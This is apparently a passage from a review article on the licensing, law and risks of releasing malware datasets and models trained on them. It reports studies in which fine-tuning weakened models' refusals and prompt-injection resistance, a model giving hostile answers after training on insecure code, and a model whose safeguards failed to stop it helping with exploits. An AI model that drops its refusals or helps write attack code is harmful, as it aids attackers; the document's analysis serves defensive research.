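The lack of benign files is a bigger problem. A researcher who develops a new way to measure programs can apply it to SOREL-20M's malware and count how much of it a detector finds. But counting false alarms requires benign programs, and Harang and Rudd provide only existing measurements, not the files themselves, for more than nine million of them. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to compare models directly.

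### What four newer datasets offer

The newer datasets with code or descriptions are mostly more open than this, but their terms are less clear.

| Dataset | Where it is | What it contains | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSStrikes | Hugging Face | Scripts, one-line commands and descriptions | No dataset licence in the paper |
| SBAN | The publisher's website | Code, assembly, binaries as text and descriptions | A request to cite the paper |
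| MASCOT | Announced for IEEE DataPort, a data archive; statistics and code are on GitHub | "Disarmed" source code | No dataset licence in the paper |
| LCCD | Zenodo, a research archive | One 22-gigabyte file | Marked "Open", with no licence named |

The word "open" in LCCD's record describes who can download the file, but doesn't settle what they may do with it, such as correcting the labels and publishing a new version. The record, which Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues created in June 2026, does help with reproducibility because it has a version number and a checksum that let two teams confirm they used exactly the same data.

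Pianese and colleagues write that they are "carefully controlling the distribution of dangerous artifacts", but they link directly to PSStrikes and describe no vetting of users. They state that they share the dataset solely for scientific reproducibility and to help people analyse generated malware safely. That statement is unlikely to bind someone who downloads the dataset without reading the paper.

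"Disarmed" means different things for different datasets. The team removed the compiled apps and programs from the released copy of MASCOT-Android but left the source code, so a user with the right tools could compile some of the projects again. SOREL-20M's disabled files, by contrast, can't run until someone alters them. Li and colleagues don't explain what they will remove from the Windows version of MASCOT.

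Publishing a list of web addresses instead would avoid copying the code, but GitHub projects can disappear, so part of the dataset could be gone after a few years. Li and colleagues call malware source code "ephemeral" in their Android paper.

It is unclear how BODMAS's terms apply to the samples reused in SBAN. BODMAS recipients must agree not to share the files. Jelodar and colleagues include binaries in SBAN for most of the samples they took from BODMAS, and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity provides a download link for all of SBAN. The SBAN team may have had permission, or may have used the public hashes to get the files elsewhere, but the paper mentions neither.

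SBAN also lists 93,711 malware samples from BODMAS, which contains only 57,293. At least 36,418 of SBAN's entries therefore can't be separate malware files from BODMAS. The SBAN team may have split some files into parts. It may also have included some of BODMAS's 77,142 benign programs, whose hashes are public too, in which case thousands of harmless programs would be labelled as malware. A record of where each file came from would show whether either happened.

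The SBAN user canalan published a trained classifier and its code without any SBAN data and tells others to obtain the dataset separately, which avoids the problem of redistributing it.

### Who can license malware

SOREL-20M and BODMAS both release malware but withhold ordinary programs because of copyright. Copyright usually arises automatically when someone writes a program, with no general exception for malware, and malware writers rarely give permission to copy their work. The datasets treat the two differently mostly for a practical reason, which is that a software company can sue over unauthorised copies of its product, whereas a malware writer would have to identify themselves to do so.

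A dataset's publisher can license only what it owns. One example is *malware-dataset* (2024), a public collection of mostly Linux malware, with analyses, from the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL). CIRCL places "everything" under the 2-clause BSD licence, a standard open-source licence, with a notice that names CIRCL as the copyright holder. The licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the material if they keep the notice and a disclaimer of liability.

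CIRCL can give this permission for the analyses and documentation that its staff wrote. It may also have rights in the selection and arrangement of the samples, if choosing them took enough creative judgement. It can't give permission for malware that other people wrote. If a researcher republishes a sample with CIRCL's analysis of it, the BSD licence covers the analysis but not the sample.

Malware authors are unlikely to object to the distribution of their code, but some samples also contain legitimate software. For example, if an attacker attaches a password stealer to a copy of a commercial photo editor, the editor's maker could object to the distribution of that file.

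CIRCL's notice is too broad, but naming no licence leaves users without clear permission to republish even the annotations, which the publisher could easily have licensed. The simplest solution is a licence that covers the annotations and the publisher's own code, with a statement that the samples remain their authors' property. Harang and Rudd come close to this. They released SOREL-20M's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the Sophos AI listing refers to separate terms of use for the data. Descriptions that a model wrote without human help may have no copyright to license, since US law, for example, requires a human author.

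### Licences on GitHub projects and advisories

Malware on GitHub sometimes has a licence chosen by its author. A permissive licence lets dataset builders republish the code if they keep the original notice. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who redistributes the code, or a modified version, to keep it under the same terms. If a project has no licence, GitHub's terms let other users view it and copy it within the site, but don't permit them to republish it in an archive such as IEEE DataPort. The MASCOT-Android paper lists each project's address, date and search term among its metadata and doesn't mention licences.

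Some datasets of ordinary software have more careful licence records. Liu, Saul and colleagues built Assemblage, a system that collects open-source projects and compiles them. According to Assemblage's *Dataset Access*, the team releases only binaries from projects with a licence and records that licence for every binary. One part, with 127,165 Rust programs, excludes copyleft and unidentified licences. A malware dataset could keep the same records for its GitHub projects, though it would lose many samples if it excluded every project without a licence. A dataset that splits projects into functions, such as MalS, would also need to link each function to its project's licence.

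Pianese and colleagues avoid the copyright issue by describing the contents of PSStrikes as "public-domain artifacts". In law, a work in the public domain has no copyright, which is different from being publicly available. PowerSploit, one of their sources, has a BSD licence, which its developers could grant only because they hold the copyright. Scripts that an analyst uploaded to a malware archive are also publicly available, but the people who wrote them haven't given up their rights.

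Copyright also protects the wording of descriptions, such as the Snyk advisories in MalCP, but not the facts in them. A dataset builder can therefore record that a package opens a reverse shell, but may need permission to reproduce Snyk's paragraph about it. European Union law separately protects databases that took substantial investment to compile, so copying a large share of an advisory database can infringe the owner's rights even if each entry is only a sentence long. Writing new descriptions from the code avoids both problems and might also give better reference answers, since MalCP's advisories contain little detail.

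### Rules of platforms and model developers

A host that objects to a dataset can also remove it. GitHub's acceptable-use policies prohibit using the site to directly support attacks, for example by delivering malware to victims, but explicitly allow posting malware for research. Li and colleagues found that GitHub rarely blocks a project just for containing malicious keywords, which is one reason they could collect so many projects.

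Hugging Face's content policy restricts attempts to transmit or generate code designed to damage computers or gain unauthorised access to them. Read literally, the policy could cover PSStrikes, which Pianese and colleagues host there, but much depends on how the company treats research material. Hugging Face also lets publishers approve each user before a download, so a team that wanted BODMAS-style checks wouldn't need to manage them by email.

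A language model's licence can restrict what people do with a dataset they already have. Pianese and colleagues excluded online-only commercial models, partly because the providers' terms prohibit malicious use even for research. They chose three downloadable models whose licences don't forbid such security work. Two use the Apache 2.0 licence, and the third has its developer's own fairly permissive terms.

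They also tested a fourth model whose licence prohibits generating malicious code, with no exception for research. They reasoned that they could still run it on their own machines. They withheld its name, the malware it generated, and the code they used to train and run it. Running a model privately makes its licence harder to enforce, but neither that nor withholding the name changes what the licence permits.

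Nobody can directly repeat the results for one of the four models because it is anonymous, even though Pianese and colleagues preferred downloadable models so that other researchers could reproduce the experiments in full. They do publish the anonymous model's size, input length and amount of training data, which may be enough for a specialist to guess which model it is.

A licence that forbids generating scripts might still allow using PSStrikes to train a model that explains them. A researcher would have to check both the model's licence and the dataset's, because permission under one doesn't override a prohibition in the other.

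### The law on possessing and sharing malware

Criminal liability for handling malware depends mainly on intent. The main international agreement is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. Article 6 requires member countries to make it a crime to produce, sell, obtain for use or distribute a program designed mainly for offences such as breaking into computers or damaging data. The offence applies only to people who act "without right" and intend that someone will use the program for such a crime. The same condition applies to possession.

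Article 6 also imposes no liability when the purpose isn't criminal, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. A dataset for training malware detectors fits that description well. But the convention works through national law, and countries may opt out of the provisions on programs or word their own offences more strictly.

The United Kingdom's version is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006. It created three offences, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison:

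- making, adapting, supplying or offering an article with the intention that someone will use it for a computer crime
- supplying or offering an article in the belief that someone is likely to use it for such a crime
- obtaining an article in order to use it for such a crime, or to supply it for that purpose

An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, so the section could in principle apply to detailed instructions or a trained model as well as to a malware file. The section does not make possession alone an offence. As enacted, it has no explicit exception for research, so a researcher has to rely on the requirements about intention and belief.

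Those requirements protect someone who downloads malware only to study it. A publisher faces more legal risk because the second offence doesn't require any wish to help criminals. A team that puts working ransomware on an open web page might expect at least one visitor to misuse it. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to believing that misuse is "likely". Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider, among other things, whether someone developed the article solely to commit computer crimes, which is true of most samples in a malware dataset.

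A publisher who vets applicants, as the BODMAS team does, has a written record of who received the files and why they wanted them, which would make it easier to show that the publisher expected lawful use. Releasing only measurements or hashes is safer still for the publisher, because the release contains no runnable malware.

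## Whether releasing annotated malware helps attackers

A description that helps a defender understand a malicious script can also help someone else write one. This is the main argument against publishing malware and descriptions together, as PSStrikes does. Pianese and colleagues defend the release by appealing to the Menlo Report, a framework for ethics in computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The report adapts older rules for research on human subjects to studies that can affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the owners of infected computers.

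### The case for release

Pianese and colleagues argue that the dataset gives attackers little, because every script was already public and the team added no new attacks. Defenders, however, need examples to prepare for attackers who use AI to produce malware in large volumes. The team concludes that the benefit outweighs the "marginal risk", meaning the risk the dataset adds to what attackers could already do.

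Marginal risk is a sensible standard, since withholding something that anyone can easily find elsewhere protects nobody. But Pianese and colleagues estimate neither the marginal risk nor the benefit, and they did not use the dataset to build or improve a detector. In their tests, the generated scripts mostly triggered the same public detection rules as the originals. This suggests that existing rules would detect much of this malware, which reduces both the danger of the dataset and the need for it.

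Of the four examples cited to show that attackers already use AI-generated malware, at least two are weak evidence. PromptLock, a ransomware program, turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The security company GoSecure described how to add AI to Medusa, an open-source attack tool. LAMEHUG is a better example, because Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported it in attacks on the country's defence sector. LAMEHUG sent written instructions to a general coding model from the Qwen family, so those attackers didn't need a model trained on malware.

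Under the Menlo Report, researchers should also keep harm as low as they reasonably can. A release that does more good than harm can still fail this standard if a more restricted release would have kept most of the benefit. Pianese and colleagues don't compare their open release with a restricted one.

### What cleaning and describing add

Critics of such a release can reply that the dataset is new even if the malware is not. Someone who wanted to train a model on public PowerShell malware would first have to find the scripts, discard broken and duplicate ones, undo the obfuscation and describe what each script does. The PSStrikes team has already done that work, which saves attackers and researchers the same amount of time.

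The paper supports this reply. Pianese and colleagues argue that models had not memorised the test scripts, because cleaning and annotating the malware created "a novel data distribution". In the ethics section, they stress that they introduce no new malicious code. Both statements can be true, because the attacks are old and the pairing of code with instructions is new. But the pairing makes the collection useful for training, and they don't discuss it in the ethics section.

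The saved work matters more to some attackers than to others. Someone who wants a single password stealer can download one. Pianese and colleagues expect state-backed groups to train their own models, but those groups need a public dataset least because they have their own malware and staff. Attackers who can fine-tune a model but would not spend months preparing the data probably gain the most.

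Malware that is already public may not stay public. If GitHub removes a project, a dataset that copied it keeps the code available. A script that only vetted VirusTotal users can download is also much less public than one on an open web page.

### Samples, descriptions and trained models

| Item | What it offers an attacker | What limits the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Malware to run or adapt | Copies often exist elsewhere, and security products may recognise them |
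| Descriptions | Ideas, a way to search the samples, and instructions for a model | A short summary leaves most of the work to the reader |
| A model trained on both | New scripts on request | The output may fail, and other models may write similar code |

The samples probably add the least risk when they are already available on other open sites. Cleaning a script makes it easier to read and change, but also removes the obfuscation that helped it avoid detection. An attacker would have to obfuscate it again, which public tools can do.

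The risk from descriptions depends on their detail. The general descriptions in AutoMalDesc, released without code, give an attacker little to work from. The step-by-step descriptions in PSStrikes could serve as instructions for a coding model even without the scripts. These descriptions also make a large collection easier to search, because someone looking for a particular kind of attack can read a few hundred summaries instead of the programs themselves.

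A model trained on annotated malware can produce variations of it for people who could not write or even read the code. The PSStrikes results don't include scores from before fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much the dataset adds to this ability. A team that publishes such a model can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

### Removing attack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Better evidence about the effect of training data comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot planned to let anyone download and modify the model, so it first tried to reduce the model's hacking ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed this ability rising as training continued. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and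 learns from the results. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

The company then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
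| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) gives the two scores for K3.1 Pro, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives its predecessor's score. Only comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro isolates the effect of removing the data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so the rise from the predecessor's 33% has several causes.

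Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The effect would look larger if the model had one attempt per task instead of three. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would succeed on about 54% of single attempts without filtering and 43% with it. Even so, filtering prevented only about a sixth of the rise from K3's score. The rest of the rise probably came from better general coding and from what K3 had already learned before the filtering.

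This makes it plausible that a dataset of 1,944 malicious scripts and commands would add little to a strong general model. It is weaker evidence about small models, which start with less ability and may gain more from specialised examples. Moonshot also tested the ability to exploit software flaws, which is a different skill from writing malware to run after breaking in.

A ready-made dataset could also help people undo some of the filtering. Anyone who can download a model can fine-tune it on the kind of material its developer removed, and this is easier if someone has already collected and described the examples. Moonshot's comparison does not cover modified copies.

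Moonshot's reason for releasing the model resembles the PSStrikes argument. The company aims not to release open models that are better at hacking than the best systems already available. Maier reports that, according to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro remains behind commercial models that had been public for at least three months. But the developer of a commercial model can monitor its use and close accounts. Baptista points out that developers have much less control over models that people run themselves.

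### Fine-tuning and refusals

Training on security data could also make a model more willing to help attackers, even if it learns no new skills. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, tested for this effect using 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers, 35% of them about malware. They compiled the pairs from security standards, incident reports, training exercises and malicious material, and used language models to improve the wording. They then fine-tuned seven open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters on this data.

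A testing tool used 275 combinations of weakness and technique to attack each model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks, and GPT-4o helped score the results from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). After fine-tuning, every model scored lower in all ten categories. Resistance to prompt injection, in which misleading input overrides a model's instructions, fell most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.95 to 0.15, and least for Phi 3 Mini, from 0.88 to 0.40.

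These effects are large, but they can't be attributed to malware, because ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned no comparison models on ordinary text. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. ElZemity and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the malicious or the benign examples caused the drop. It is also unclear how much real malware the dataset contains, because they list malware code among their sources but later describe the malicious samples as "benign pseudocode", an outline of a program that does not run. Several of the ten categories, such as misinformation and excessive use of computing resources, have little to do with refusing to write malware.

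After fine-tuning, the same models' scores on a set of 10,000 security questions rose by an average of 14 percentage points. Part of that gain may only reflect better formatting. Phi 3 Mini rose from 5% to 19%, but guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%, so it had probably been giving answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

A dataset that weakens refusals removes very little protection if the attacker starts with a model that seldom refuses, such as Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint test by British and US government institutes, K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or other attacks.

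Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. It did not do so after training on similar examples in which the user had asked for insecure code for a security class, so the context of the request seems to matter as well as the code.

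That code consisted of ordinary programs with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, whereas PSStrikes scripts were written to do harm. The PSStrikes instructions also ask for the harmful steps openly, so the model doesn't learn to deceive the user about what the code does. That might weaken the wider effect, but training on openly harmful requests could cause problems of its own. Pianese and colleagues compared the generated scripts' wording, quality and recorded behaviour, none of which would reveal a change in how the model answers other questions.

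A model trained to explain malware produces descriptions instead of attacks, so it may be less likely to change in this way. But anyone who has both the code and the descriptions can swap the input and output and train a model to write the code.

### How much AI-linked malware reaches victims

The case for caution would be stronger if AI-generated malware were already causing widespread harm. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 (3%) appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection software. The rest existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and most of the 405 samples were demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions.

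The count is good evidence that the number of AI-linked samples on public sites exaggerates how often criminals use them. But Palo Alto Networks sees only its own customers' computers, so some of the other 393 may have reached other companies' customers or people with no security product.

The definition of "AI-linked" also adds irrelevant samples to the count, because it includes malware that merely imitates an AI brand, such as a fake chatbot app, which a criminal can write without using AI. Unit 42 may also have missed relevant samples, because malware written by a model can look ordinary and leave no sign of its origin.

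*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) draws a broader conclusion from the same analysis, but comparing success rates would require knowing how many of 405 similar samples made without AI reached the same computers. Many ordinary samples on VirusTotal might not appear on those computers either. A count of samples is also a poor measure of harm, because a single successful ransomware attack can cause more damage than hundreds of failed ones.

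McBroom writes that existing products catch this malware the same way they catch any other, because AI changes how people write the code but not how it runs. This fits the PSStrikes results, although Palo Alto Networks sells those products. The Unit 42 figures don't separate out malware produced by models trained on a public dataset, so they can't show whether releasing such a dataset helps attackers.

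### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Researchers need a set of test requests to measure whether training on a dataset makes a model more likely to write malware when asked. Many existing collections mix requests for working malicious code with requests to explain how an attack works. A model could refuse every request of one kind and accept every request of the other, and a single refusal rate would not show the difference.

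*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, May 2026) separates requests for code from requests for knowledge. Five language models labeled each of 3,133 prompts from four public collections as one or the other, and each prompt was assigned the majority label. The resulting bank has 1,554 requests for code, with 388 requests for knowledge as a comparison set.

All five models gave a usable answer for 2,488 prompts. Agreement on these prompts was 0.876 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The models were unanimous on 2,170 prompts, or 69.3% of the full set and 87% of those that all five labelled. More prompts had a missing answer than a disagreement.

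Some of the other figures are less reliable. Young and Moody report that every prompt received at least three votes for its label, but their own breakdown includes prompts with only two. They also report a perfect kappa of 1 for one source, MalwareBench, which is unrelated to the npm dataset of the same name. All five models labelled all 320 of its prompts as requests for code, so chance agreement is also 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

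The most informative result is the kappa of 0.775 on CySecBench, which has many borderline requests. No people labelled any of the prompts, so these figures show that the models agree but not that their labels are correct. But the task is fairly easy, because the label depends only on whether the user wants a program or text.

That rule doesn't sort requests by danger. A detailed plan for an attack counts as knowledge, while a request for a simple prank program counts as code. The step-by-step descriptions in PSStrikes would also count as knowledge, although they are meant to make a model write the code.

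Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, cite their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all requests for knowledge but far fewer requests for code. The gaps ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If that result holds up, coding models are more willing to help when the answer is more directly usable. But all 388 knowledge requests come from a general collection of harmful requests, some of which have nothing to do with computers, so the models may have reacted to the subject of a request rather than to whether it asked for code or knowledge.

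That paper mainly reviews thirteen collections of malicious coding requests, of 100 to 12,662 prompts each. None reports how well independent annotators agreed on whether a model had refused, though this matters less for those that test the result by running the code. Anyone can access all thirteen, and none describes how to have material removed.

Young and Moody found no licence for five of the collections on the pages they checked, though the code repositories might include one. Even a stated licence can be unclear. Their review lists CySecBench under a Creative Commons licence, but their paper on the prompt bank lists it under the MIT software licence.

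### Comparing safeguards

| Safeguard | What it restricts | Main weakness | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Who receives code and detailed steps | Fails if the same material is open elsewhere | Delay, and some researchers may not qualify |
| Descriptions without steps | Ready-made instructions | A capable model can fill in the steps | Descriptions are harder to check against the code |
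| Withholding trained models | A ready-made malware generator | Anyone with the pairs can train another | Others can't test the same model |
| Tests before and after training | Nothing directly | Results apply only to the models tested | Computing time and expertise |

Under staged access, a team could publish hashes, labels and short summaries, and give the scripts and detailed steps only to approved researchers. This works best before anything is public. Young and Moody plan to restrict the text of their prompts to researchers who apply, and they forbid using it to train models to write more malware. They also promise to remove a source's prompts within 30 days if its authors ask. But the original collections remain open, and the published labels let anyone reconstruct at least part of the prompt bank, so the restriction gives little protection against someone willing to do that work. A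 similar restriction might protect PSStrikes better, since its descriptions had not existed before, but copies of the open release may already have spread.

A description reveals less if it leaves out the steps. An analyst who reads "Reminds borrowers about overdue books" learns what a library script is for but not how to build it. A good programmer or a current coding model could still write the script from that sentence, so this safeguard becomes weaker as models improve. Leaving out the steps also removes the detail that makes PSStrikes descriptions easy to check. A sensible compromise would be to publish the summaries and restrict access to the steps.

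Withholding a trained model makes sense only if the team also restricts the training pairs. Pianese and colleagues argue that attackers could fine-tune small models on consumer hardware. If they are right, an open dataset gives those attackers most of what they need to build the model themselves. The law may also limit the release of such models. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

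Testing a model before and after training would remove some of the guesswork about marginal risk. The team would fine-tune one copy of the model on the malware dataset and another on the same amount of harmless code in the same language. Suppose the original model succeeds at 40% of a set of malware-writing tasks, the copy trained on harmless code at 52%, and the copy trained on malware at 55%. Fine-tuning on malware would have raised the score by 15 points, with 12 due to ordinary practice with the language and only 3 to the malware itself. If the copy trained on harmless code had scored 42%, the malware would have added 13 points, and the case for restricting the dataset would be much stronger.

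The team could also give the same three models the requests in the prompt bank to see whether refusals had weakened, and a set of unrelated questions to look for wider changes in behaviour. It should test both a small model and a strong one, since the dataset may help the small one more. It should run the tests before publishing the data, while it can still restrict access.
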